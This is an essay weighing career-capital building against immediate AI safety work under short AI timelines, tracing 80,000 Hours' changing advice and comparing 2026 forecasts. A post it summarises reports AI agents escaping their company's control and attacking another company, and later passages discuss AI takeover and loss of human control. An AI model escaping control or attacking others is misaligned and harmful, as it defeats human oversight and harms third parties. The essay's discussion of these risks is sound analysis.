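# Building career capital or entering AI safety work now when AI timelines are short

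## The choice and what career capital means

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can now work on research into keeping AI systems under human control, on laws and standards, in computer security, in communications, or in running the organisations that employ these people. They can first spend some years building skills, qualifications and contacts, or start applying for jobs at once. People in other professions face a similar choice, but it is harder in AI because the technology may change the world before a long training is over.

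A 23-year-old computer science graduate might have two offers. One is a PhD place in machine learning, the field behind today's AI systems. It would take about five years on a modest stipend, and she would leave with some publications and a supervisor whose recommendation carries weight. The other is a six-month fellowship working on an AI safety project under an experienced researcher. It could lead to a job within the year, but that isn't guaranteed. If she takes the PhD, she may spend most of her twenties on work that does little about the risks that worry her. Choosing the fellowship means giving up a doctorate, which some employers require, and the university may not offer her the place again.

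*Direct work* is a job whose output should itself reduce risks from AI. A *detour* is a period spent mainly on preparation, which delays direct work. *Career capital* is what a detour should produce.

### What counts as career capital

The usual definition of career capital in this field comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and advises people who want one. *Career capital*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of its career guide, defines the term as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later, and divides it into five components.

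Skills and knowledge matter most, since they are what a person has to offer, and people learn them best in a job that stretches them and gives them a lot of feedback. Connections are the collaborators, mentors and friends through whom people find many jobs and get much of their work done. Credentials are anything that proves a person's skills to an employer, such as a degree, a reference, a good blog or a public collection of code. Character means traits such as integrity, humility and sound judgement. Colleagues and incentives shape it over the years, and according to the guide, it determines how someone will act when they face a high-stakes decision. Runway is how long a person could live comfortably with no income. It depends on their savings and how far they could cut their spending, and it makes a risky move affordable.

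The guide credits the term to *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a 2012 book by the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose own meaning is narrower than the guide's. In a Chicago Booth podcast interview about the book, under the same title, he described career capital as the "sum total of your rare and valuable skills", which people can trade for autonomy and other things that make work satisfying. The phrase is older than his book. Inkson and Arthur's *How to Be a Successful Career Capitalist* (2001) used the idea a decade earlier, and Cathy Brown and Tracey Wond, in the LSE Business Review, trace it to 1990s management research that distinguished knowing why, knowing how and knowing whom.

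Brown and Wond add that the value of career capital depends on where a person tries to use it, which the word "capital" tends to obscure. A doctorate in machine learning counts for more in a research laboratory than in a legislator's office. For the same reason, Newport advises people who change field to move to a place where their existing skills still count. His interviewer described a man with about ten years in information technology who wanted to analyse companies for investors. The man joined an investment firm on the technology side, and Newport approved. An experienced security engineer who starts securing AI systems makes the same sort of move, and needs much less preparation than one who wants to become a researcher.

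### The ordinary case for preparing first

In most professions people become far more productive over time. Earnings are the easiest measure of this. In a large American study that 80,000 Hours cites, average pay rises by about 127 percent between ages 25 and 55, peaking at around 50. Earnings grow fastest early in a career. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed a group of workers between 1978 and 2022 and found that their earnings grew by about 6.5 percent a year at ages 18 to 24, 3.3 percent at 25 to 34, 1.9 percent at 35 to 44 and 0.1 percent at 45 to 54. At ages 18 to 24, earnings grew by 9.2 percent a year for workers with a bachelor's degree and 2.4 percent for those without a high school diploma.

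Income is only a rough proxy for impact, so the guide also looks at output. Researchers and artists tend to peak somewhere between 30 and 60, when they produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. The age varies a good deal by field:

| Field | Approximate age of peak output |
|---|---|
| Theoretical physics, lyric poetry, pure mathematics | 30 |
| Psychology, chemistry | 40 |
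| Novel writing, history, philosophy, medicine | 50 |
| Business (average age of S&P 500 chief executives) | 55 |
| Politics (average age of first-term US presidents) | 55 |

The figures for business and politics show when people hold top posts, which depends on elections and on waiting one's turn as well as on ability, so they don't really measure output. Still, anyone who wants to influence policy from such a post has to plan for the wait. The 118th US Congress had 3.69 members for every million Americans in their sixties and about 0.8 for every million in their thirties.

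Company founders follow the same pattern, despite their reputation for youth. The average founder of a software startup is 40, and a founder aged 50 is about twice as likely as one aged 30 to sell the company or take it public successfully. The guide attributes this partly to skill and partly to the contacts people accumulate.

80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) describes impact as heavy-tailed across jobs, meaning that a small number of jobs account for a large share of the good that people do. Career capital is one of the main ways into those jobs, so on this view someone who skips the preparation loses much more impact later than they gain now.

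I think this evidence supports the PhD less than it seems to, because the numbers mostly come from people who were already doing the work. The historian who peaks at 50 has been writing history since her twenties. The curves are good evidence that the graduate will be much better at her job in twenty years, whether she does the PhD or starts direct work tomorrow.

The case for a detour depends on evidence that some early jobs teach much less than others. The guide offers the story of Kate, who went to work at a nonprofit straight from university and soon reached a ceiling. She then went back to the corporate sector for several years, and she now believes she would have been further ahead had she started there. The guide also reports that nonprofit leaders often recommend training elsewhere first. Their advice is useful, but it is only testimony, and it concerns nonprofits in general.

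The age curves also come mostly from old, established fields. The psychologist Anders Ericsson found that world-class performance, especially in skills such as chess, music and science, usually takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. A new field has less expertise to acquire, according to the guide's own notes, and a newcomer reaches the frontier sooner. AI safety is much closer to being a new field than medicine is.

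### Why a near date weakens the case

Reasoning from these curves assumes that people have decades to use what they learn. The name 80,000 Hours reflects this assumption. Todd's *80,000 Hours*, the book edition of the guide, counts a career as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. A five-year PhD takes an eighth of that and leaves 35 years to use it. If the graduate had only eight years in which her work could affect how advanced AI turns out, a number chosen purely for illustration, the PhD would take five of them and leave three. She would be 31 when the eight years ended, well below the age of most of the peaks in the table.

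Those years are her *planning horizon*, and its length depends on when AI reaches certain milestones. People in the field name several, which are easy to mix up.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, intended it to be more inclusive than existing alternatives, but it still sets a very high bar. A technology that made office work much faster would not qualify. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

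*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, described it more simply in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi as an AI that one could ask to do almost any job a person can do at a computer. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry explains that AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. The two could therefore arrive at different times, because companies and governments might take years to put a very capable system to use.

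*Automated AI R&D* is the point at which AI systems can do AI research and development without human researchers. It gets separate attention because it could bring the other milestones closer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how. As AI systems get better at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. If this loop is strong enough, years of progress could take months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they list what might slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs.

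Even this milestone has looser and stricter versions. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked about systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Its earlier, narrower definition required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The industry has arguably met the looser standard already. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, so the stricter standard remains unmet. A forecast is of little use to someone planning a career if it is unclear which version it concerns.

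A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they give to AI reaching a stated milestone by various dates. *Short timelines* put much of the probability within about five years. They weaken the case for building career capital first, most obviously because they leave fewer years to make up for the time it takes. They also imply a higher chance that companies and governments will make important decisions while the graduate is still studying, and that AI systems will be able to do the work she is training for.

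There is some evidence that people train less when they have less time to live. Huntington disease is an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life, and a child of an affected parent may or may not carry the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started with identical risks and found that those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with roughly 10% less demand for college. The parallel is loose, since a career planner has only a contested forecast to go on, and the study measures what people do, not what they should do. Even so, the response was proportionate, and many people with less time presumably still trained.

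A short, well-chosen investment in career capital can be worthwhile even on a horizon of a few years if the gain is large enough. Earnings grow fastest in the early years of a career, which suggests that the first investments bring the largest gains. 80,000 Hours adds that nobody should be certain AGI will arrive soon, so a planner has to give some weight to longer timelines too.

### Two bundles

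Direct work also builds career capital, so the graduate's offers are less opposed than they first appear. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer for people considering AI safety work, claims that a job in the field is often the best way both to have an impact relatively soon and to gain relevant skills, connections and credentials. People learn a job's skills by doing it, and they meet the colleagues who will be hiring next year.

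The career guide gives the example of choosing between two years at a nonprofit and two years at the consultancy Deloitte followed by a move to the nonprofit. Deloitte is worth it only if the person then joins the nonprofit at a significantly more senior level. Otherwise they have lost two years of impact, and the contacts they made are what the guide calls "random accountants".

Daniel Ziegler is the guide's best example from AI. Just out of college and able to code, he wrote to Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to get into technical safety research. He and a housemate then spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. They read 20 to 30 key papers and practised writing the main algorithms. Ziegler got a research engineering post on OpenAI's safety team and went on to publish in the field. Rashida Polk,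 a nurse for eight years, joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. Lauren Kuhns, by contrast, continued into a psychology PhD despite her doubts. She did not enjoy it, and afterwards found it was not much help in getting the jobs she wanted.

These stories show that quick entry is possible and that a long degree can disappoint, but not how likely either is. An advisory organisation picked them, and it did not report how many people wrote a similar email and heard nothing. Kate's first job was also direct work, and she learned too little from it.

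The graduate has to compare both the present impact and the future position that each option offers. The PhD would probably give her stronger formal credentials and deeper research skill. The fellowship would probably give her better connections within AI safety, and she would find out within months whether she is any good at the work. Either could leave her with more runway, since a PhD stipend leaves little to save but is steady for five years, while the fellowship may end with no job. The effect on her character depends on her colleagues, and she can learn something about them by visiting both places.

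She should also expect a slow start wherever she goes. Brown and Wond interviewed 36 business leaders who had recently changed roles inside one multinational, and some took up to 18 months to settle in. A newcomer to AI safety may need as long, and doing an unrelated PhD first would only delay the start of that adjustment.

The choice is different for someone who already has a lot of career capital. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and the episode contrasts a fresh graduate with a senior government official. The official can use their existing position this year and would gain little from another degree, while the graduate has less to offer now and would benefit more from training.

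An offer's details matter as much as its label. A fellowship can consist mostly of classes, while a PhD can consist mostly of safety research if the supervisor works on it and the student may choose her topic. If she could begin that research in the second year of a five-year PhD, the detour would last about one year, and she would spend the other four on direct work and finish with a doctorate.

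## How career advisers changed their recommendation

The graduate with a PhD place and a fellowship offer would probably look for advice online, and the advice she found would depend on when the page was written. 80,000 Hours has answered her question several times since 2014, but its answers differ a good deal and some of the pages are undated. The table lists the main positions in chronological order. All but the last come from 80,000 Hours or its staff.

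| Date | Advice to someone starting out | AI forecast behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Build career capital first, with immediate impact as a tie-breaker | None |
| April 2017 | The same, with flexible skills for anyone unsure which problem matters most | None |
| Late 2017 to 2019 | Build capital specific to a pressing problem | No date, though help now had gained value relative to help later |
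| 2023 | Don't rush into AI work merely because timelines might be short | Made-up probabilities, for illustration |
| 2025 | Apply now if experienced, otherwise spend one to three years on a useful skill | A chance of an AGI-driven explosion in technology before 2030 that is high enough to act on |
| May 2026 | Try to move into AI work within months | Automated AI R&D: about 10 percent in 2026, 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
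| August 2026 | In policy, get into position for a few critical moments | Automated AI R&D in roughly one to four years |

### 2014 to 2017: build first

The early position comes from 80,000 Hours' *Should you wait to make a difference?*, first published in October 2014 and updated in April 2017. The first version compares working at a charity next year with going to graduate school. It uses a simple model from Paul Christiano, who later became a well-known AI safety researcher.

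Suppose someone spends a unit of money or effort on malaria nets. Fewer people fall ill, they become more productive and help those around them, and eventually the benefits have spread so widely that they grow at the same rate as the world's assets in general, *g*. Everything the nets achieve before that point counts as a one-off multiplier, *m*, which is larger for better projects. A person who waits a year can invest the unit in their own abilities at a return *r*, but loses a year of growth at *g*. In symbols, waiting comes out ahead when

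(1 + r) / (1 + g) × m₂ / m₁ > 1

where m₁ is the multiplier on effort spent today and m₂ the multiplier on effort spent in a year's time.

80,000 Hours suggested a couple of percent a year for *g*, since Western economies grew by 1.9 percent a year over the twentieth century. It estimated the return on an undergraduate degree at 10 to 15 percent. With *r* at 10 percent and *g* at 2 percent, the first fraction is about 1.08. Waiting is then better unless opportunities to do good lose more than about 7 percent of their value during the year.

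80,000 Hours expected opportunities to help to hold their value or even improve, because young people get wiser quickly and serious research into effective charity had only just begun. Expecting a sharp fall meant believing that the present was an unusual time, and the organisation was initially sceptical of such claims. The claim that AI timelines are short is one of them. If AI may soon close off the chance to help, m₂ is much lower than m₁, and the same formula favours acting now instead of building career capital first.

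In 2014, 80,000 Hours advised people to build skills and resources from age 18 until between 30 and 50, depending on the field, and then turn towards giving back. It said that someone choosing between two jobs should take the one that built more career capital and use immediate impact to break ties. It still saw some reasons to do good straight away, because doing so teaches people what works, introduces them to collaborators, and keeps up a habit they might otherwise lose. It also made an exception for people who coordinate with a group. If a group ought to save 80 percent of its resources and is on course to save 90 percent, an individual member should probably spend, even if saving is right on average.

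In the April 2017 version, 80,000 Hours removed the algebra and added a question about urgency. It still advised people early in their careers to build career capital. After that, people working on urgent problems should give more weight to short-run impact, while those working on less urgent ones could keep building capital. The organisation thought a fast-growing, unexplored area probably needed donations sooner rather than later. The article doesn't mention AI safety, though it would have been a good example in 2017. It advised readers who were unsure which problem mattered most to learn transferable skills such as marketing and management.

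80,000 Hours gave similar advice in its career guide at the time. It said that people probably have most impact in their forties, and that the most important problems will have changed unpredictably by then, so skills that are useful anywhere are the safest to build. The chapter on career capital prominently featured management consulting and other prestigious corporate jobs. This advice is reasonable for a reader who has twenty years to wait and no firm view about what to work on. A reader who has already settled on AI needs much less flexibility, however far off advanced AI may be.

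### 2017 to 2019: narrower capital

80,000 Hours itself settled on a short list of problems. In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), it reported that it had spent the year moving engaged readers into its top priority career paths. It counted 50 changes of plan that scored 10 on its own scale of impact, up from 19 the year before. It also advised readers to concentrate on career capital that applies directly to the problems that look most important now, which was almost the reverse of the guide's advice.

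80,000 Hours had three reasons for the change. Specialised career capital is usually more useful to someone who already knows which problem they want to work on. Jobs with high immediate impact can also be good training. And in some priority paths, organisations valued having a committed person now much more than having one some years later, and the difference seemed to be growing. Only this last reason concerns timing, and it is hard to interpret. Employers who thought AI was coming sooner would value immediate help more, but so would employers in a small new field that was short of staff.

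80,000 Hours withdrew its advice on consulting as part of the same rethink. By 2019 it thought people with an offer from a top consulting firm could probably find an even better option for their career capital if they searched more widely, and it put the chance at 65 percent or more. It had in mind research posts at leading think tanks, jobs with members of Congress, graduate study in economics or machine learning, promising startups, and some non-technical jobs at AI laboratories. It accepted that its own guide was partly to blame for the belief that consulting was the best start. Its advisers had met people with relevant doctorates from top programmes who thought they still needed to spend time at a consultancy.

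80,000 Hours compared consulting with a job at a good nonprofit in a priority area, and found consulting clearly ahead only on savings. New consultants rarely manage anyone for some years, while junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers much sooner. Consultants learn how very large companies run, but most of the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 employees or were academic institutes. A consultancy's name impresses employers, but anyone who can get a consulting offer can usually prove their general ability another way.

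80,000 Hours also drew on about seven years of watching the people it advised. Those who took corporate jobs and later returned to impact-focused work didn't seem to have gained more useful skills or reached more senior positions than those who had done such work all along, though they weren't obviously worse off. This is an impression not backed by numbers, and the two groups may have differed from the start. It is still enough to support the new advice, because if two routes leave a person equally well placed, the one that does some good along the way is better.

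Consulting remained a sensible choice for people who wanted to earn money to donate, for some who planned to work on global health, and for people in Europe, where good startup jobs were scarcer. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* is an undated podcast description that seems to belong to a later edition of the guide. Its examples of good career capital include information security and knowledge of China, but not consulting.

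80,000 Hours dropped its old advice on consulting because more direct routes seemed to teach at least as much. That reason didn't depend on when AI would arrive, so even someone who thinks AGI is forty years away has no reason to return to the old advice.

80,000 Hours left its old pages up, however. A reader complained on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), that newcomers to the 80,000 Hours website would find the guide and learn to build flexible skills, while few would open the annual review that gave the opposite advice. The website's career quiz had also recommended the British civil service to this reader, whatever answers they gave. 80,000 Hours agreed that leaving the guide unmarked was a mistake, blamed a shortage of writing time, and put a note at the top of the chapter.

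80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists the problem, under the December 2017 review, as "People misunderstand our views on career capital". That wording is a little unfair to readers who had correctly understood a page that was out of date. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours admitted more plainly that it still hadn't updated its writing on career capital.

### Ngo's objection

The turn towards narrow capital had critics. Richard Ngo (2019), who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* that most people in effective altruism should spend at least their first few years on career capital rather than direct work. He worried that talk of a "skill gap" would lead people to neglect credentials, contacts and money, which often matter as much as skill. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that Jason Matheny founded with a team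 who knew American politics and had good contacts in it.

Ngo thought the best mentors for most skills worked outside the movement. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, once their supervisor's time is counted. After some years elsewhere, the same person might be more than ten times as valuable, though he was very unsure of that figure and asked for other views. He also doubted that the community could pick the right careers in advance. Politics had become a recommended path only recently, and by then people who might have been well placed in it had gone into something else.

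He thought social pressure made this worse. The people who gave out money and advice mostly worked at effective altruist organisations, newcomers admired them, and each organisation wanted as many applicants as possible. A graduate could conclude that jobs there were the obvious choice without anyone having argued that they were.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied under the post and agreed with much of it, including that people should think about their impact over decades and that most of the best jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. But the staff member drew the opposite lesson from Matheny's career, arguing that his contacts were so valuable because they were in national security and technology policy, and that ten years at a consultancy would have given him prestige but no means of founding CSET. The staff member suggested asking which option would leave a person further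 along in a priority path after five to ten years. In the organisation's experience, it was more often the narrower option.

Ngo answered that he wasn't defending consulting specifically, and that a good think tank would be an excellent place to start. Few new graduates could get such a job, so most faced a harder choice. The remaining disagreement was mainly about how well skills transfer and how likely the community was to change its mind about what mattered. Each side's evidence was one good anecdote and a general impression, and both cited the same man.

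Neither side appealed to an AI deadline. A five-to-ten-year test makes sense only if the person can still do useful work afterward. A close deadline would weaken Ngo's case most, because his case depends on later years being worth far more than early ones. But his point that nobody can predict which experience will be needed doesn't depend on long timelines.

### 2023: a warning against rushing

By 2023 advisers were meeting people with the opposite problem of feeling obliged to work directly on AI immediately. Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisers at 80,000 Hours, included this among ten common mistakes he discussed with host Luisa Rodriguez on the organisation's podcast.

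Lawsen accepted one version of the argument for rushing. If someone knows that AI is a few years away and that all work after its arrival will be useless, they shouldn't plan a 15-year career with ten years of preparation. But he had never heard anyone sensible claim to know the year. People who say they have "ten-year timelines" usually mean a 50 percent chance within ten years, which leaves an equal chance of a longer wait. The most likely year for AI to arrive also may not be the year when a particular person can help most. Someone who needs five years to become useful will contribute little if AGI comes in three, whatever they do today, so they might as well prepare for futures where they can help. Lawsen said that his numbers were only illustrative.

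Rodriguez had felt guilty about not working on AI governance until someone told her that if AGI arrived very soon, mid-career people who already knew the issues would be the ones to help. Lawsen had seen new graduates turn down good engineering internships to do independent research, with little feedback and little to show an employer afterwards. He had also seen university students run a student group they disliked when they could have been getting good at research.

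He thought people should accept a direct work job, such as research engineering, if it was the job they most wanted and an organisation they rated highly offered it, because it would also prepare them for later. He objected to poor substitutes that people chose because they felt they had to do something now.

The choice then depends on how long it takes to become useful, and the later advice differs from Lawsen's on this as much as it does on AI timelines.

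### 2025 and 2026: apply now if possible

80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AGI in 2025, for reasons it gave in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), and published the AGI primer the same year. By then it thought many outsiders could be useful soon, after a little retraining, because the field is so new. It advised people with some work experience, from about 25 upwards, to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field, and then apply for jobs. If that failed, it suggested asking people in the field how best to spend the next three to twelve months, and then doing that.

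Beginners should usually try a round of applications too, especially if they are technical. In most cases, 80,000 Hours expected them to need at least one to three years of skill-building first. Its suggestions included machine learning engineering, policy, information security, communications and running organisations. Finishing college or taking a master's degree in machine learning could still be sensible. A job unrelated to AI could be too, because two years of doing something very well may lead to more opportunities than four mediocre years in the field.

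The primer also gives a rule of thumb that, other things equal, people under 24 should typically focus more on career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those between 25 and 30 could go either way. At 23, the graduate is just young enough for the advice to focus on career capital. The rule doesn't cover people aged 24, and the advice to apply at once from 25 is slightly at odds with the rule's view that people of that age could go either way. 80,000 Hours didn't mean the numbers to be exact, and added that a lot depends on a person's specific opportunities.

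Age matters in this rule for a different reason than it did in 2014. Then, younger people had more years left to use what they learned, and someone who learned to program at 64 would have only one. If AI sets the deadline, a 23-year-old and a 35-year-old have the same number of years to plan for. They still differ, like the fresh graduate and the senior official, in how much they already have to offer, but age is only a rough guide to that. A 23-year-old who has already published safety research should probably read the advice for people over 30, and a 35-year-old with no relevant skills may need the advice for beginners.

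According to the primer, the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 was high enough to act on. Until January 2026, the 80,000 Hours page about its new strategy referred to AGI by 2030. The page now reads "within the next decade", and 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote that it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, with neither probability above 50 percent.

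This made little difference to the advice. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours still regards career capital as the normal priority at the very start of a career. It also warns against spending years on generic credentials, and says that consulting, finance and law, the old guide's standard recommendations, are often "an expensive form of procrastination". People who expect AI to change everything within five years should require a stronger reason for any delay.

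Todd himself sounded more urgent when he spoke to Qureshi in May 2026, the week the guide came out as a book. In February he had been shocked to hear some of the forecasters with the best records on AI give about a 10 percent chance that AI research would be automated that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2028. Both estimates are for automated AI R&D, so they don't contradict the footnote, which is about AGI. Todd also described slower scenarios, but he thought many people could move into AI work within a couple of months.

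The recommendation also changed because more jobs were available. In 2019, the 80,000 Hours reply to Ngo warned that effective altruist organisations advertised few jobs at any one time, and that a new graduate should expect to apply for tens of jobs before getting one. The 2025 primer pointed to hundreds of jobs, most of them not technical. Todd added that organisations he considered impactful often reported their worst shortages in operations, and that they also badly needed people in communications and policy. Someone with ten years in business therefore had more to offer than before, regardless of when AGI would arrive.

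A few other organisations now share the work. 80,000 Hours mentions Successif and Halcyon as specialists in mid-career changes, and Todd recommends a BlueDot course for learning the basics. 80,000 Hours names Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives for people who want to work on something else.

### August 2026: careers that turn on a few moments

In an August 2026 post on the EA Forum, one writer on policy careers went further and argued that people should aim their careers at the next one to four years. The writer thought AI systems might be able to take over AI research and development in about four years, and put the chance of this being possible within one year at roughly 10 percent. AI agents had also recently broken out of their own company's control and attacked another company, and policy ideas that nobody would have taken seriously in the spring were under discussion.

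The post contrasts two kinds of career. In a steady career, a person has about the same impact each year for thirty years or more, perhaps rising gently with seniority. Several early years of low impact take little away from the total if they raise impact in all the later years. In the other kind, a few short periods account for most of the total impact, and nobody knows when they will come. The writer compares these periods with March 2020, when governments suddenly needed people who understood pandemics. A six-year PhD, which is easy to defend in a steady career, is very hard to defend in this kind.

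So the writer recommends preparing broadly, staying close to where decisions are made, keeping enough freedom to move at short notice, and planning a few months at a time. The writer also reassures beginners that many AI policy questions are so new that someone can read nearly everything on one of them in a few months. The writer has seen many people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow topic within a year.

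The pandemic comparison supports preparation more than the one-to-four-year figure might suggest. The post acknowledges that some of the people who mattered in March 2020 had spent years writing plans that became important, while others were well placed and quick. If critical moments are rare and unpredictable, being ready beforehand is very valuable, and someone who skips all training to be on the spot may have nothing to contribute. The argument counts mainly against preparation that ties someone down or is useful only once it is finished. The examples of quick success have the same weakness as Ziegler's story, because the writer doesn't say how many people tried and failed.

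The 2026 advice to prepare broadly resembles Ngo's. He wanted breadth because the movement might change its priorities over a decade or two, while the 2026 writer expected useful openings to change from month to month. Broad training that takes ten years would not help people respond to such rapid changes, but contacts in several parts of government might.

### What the advisers kept

Throughout these changes, from 2014, when it had no AI forecast, to 2026, 80,000 Hours kept telling its youngest readers to put the most weight on career capital. Ngo and Lawsen agreed. The August 2026 post puts much less weight on age, but it also assumes that a newcomer will study hard for a year or so.

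Advisers also kept telling people to stay involved with the problem while they trained. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2014 that people whose jobs did little direct good give 10 percent of their income. In 2026 it suggested giving 1 percent, attending conferences or volunteering. Both times it worried that people would drift away from their original aims, though they have less time to do so in one year of training than in fifteen.

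The idea that a directly useful job can be the best training predates the interest in short timelines. 80,000 Hours mentioned it in passing in the 2017 version of the article, hoping readers would "ideally" find something that was both useful and good training. By 2019 it was one of the main arguments against consulting, and in 2025 it became a reason to apply for AI jobs immediately. Someone who doubts every date in the table can still act on the idea, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

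Forecasts had more influence on how long advisers told people to prepare. In 2014 a person might reasonably have invested in themselves until 40, but the 2025 primer gives most beginners one to three years, and by 2026 some advice recommends only months. Growth in the field and in entry-level jobs would have shortened preparation anyway, but probably not by that much. When the graduate finds a page that recommends long preparation, she should check whether its author considered short AI timelines and disagreed with them, or wrote before the question came up. The 2014 article doesn't discuss AI timelines, so it isn't evidence against short ones.

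## Choosing the deadline and the forecast to plan with

The graduate can't say how long her planning horizon is until she decides which event would end it, and "when AI arrives" is too vague. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists six events people may be counting down to: a system with some particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, AI systems taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, an obvious takeover by AI systems, and everyone's death. Years could separate these events, so she can't use a forecast for one of them to judge whether a PhD finished in 2032 would come too late.

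### What would end the chance to help

The earliest serious candidate for the deadline is the automation of AI R&D. In his interview with Qureshi, Todd suggested that a company with AI systems able to do AI research could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers, and might get five years of progress in one. The most important choices would then be made within months, inside a few companies, with people doing less and less of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably share their aims. If they used it to build its successors anyway, humanity would be in an extremely bad position. On this view, most safety work that isn't ready when AI R&D is automated would come too late.

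In its 2025 primer, 80,000 Hours sets a later deadline. It expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI, while AI improves rapidly and companies first put it to use. With AGI possibly three to five years away, that meant planning for 4 to 15 years, until sometime between roughly 2029 and 2040. 80,000 Hours gives no calculation for the one-to-ten-year range, so the range is best read as a judgement.

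The two views differ mainly over what people can still do once AI systems run the research. If the systems improve for ten months under little supervision, expecting even one more year of opportunity looks optimistic. If the process takes several years, or governments step in, many of the big decisions come after AI has taken over the research. Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* places the greatest danger between human-level AI and superhuman planning and research, which favours a later deadline. Mowshowitz's own estimates also imply a gap between AI taking over AI research and humanity passing the point of no return. He puts the odds of the first happening in 2027 at somewhat below even, and considers the second unlikely that year.

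AGI is a poor choice of deadline, because nobody's chance to help ends on the day a system passes a test. It is the most convenient choice, though, because many public forecasts are about it.

80,000 Hours also describes an event that fits the planner's question better, the first deployment of systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. After that, human decisions would make much less difference. None of the main forecasts covers this event, and people might not notice it happening. In November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In response, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

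The latest deadline someone could choose is the end of the transition, when institutions have adapted to advanced AI. This could suit someone who works on the moral status of digital minds or on sharing the benefits of AI, since much of that work becomes practical only when the systems exist. For most other people it is too optimistic, because it includes years when humans may have little influence over what happens.

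For most planners, the best deadline is the deployment of AI that could lock in a future. They can estimate its date by adding a gap to a forecast of when AI R&D will be automated. Someone who wants to make the first automated researchers safe should assume almost no gap, because that work has to be ready when those systems are. Someone advising a legislature might reasonably add a few years.

### The forecasts in November 2026

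The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes detailed forecasts and revises them every few months. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, which exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

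In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder, the dates by which each thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The November revision moved them much further.

Two outside groups provide a comparison. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and its figures below come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered a panel of experts and people with excellent forecasting records. The table also includes estimates from this year's career advice.

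| Forecaster and date (2026) | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters whom Todd met, February | AI systems begin to automate AI research | About 10% during 2026 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, by May | Automated AI R&D | 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
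| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | Median: August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | Median: October 2032 | None stated |
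| Writer on policy careers, August | AI systems able to take over AI R&D | About 10% within a year; likely in about four | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |

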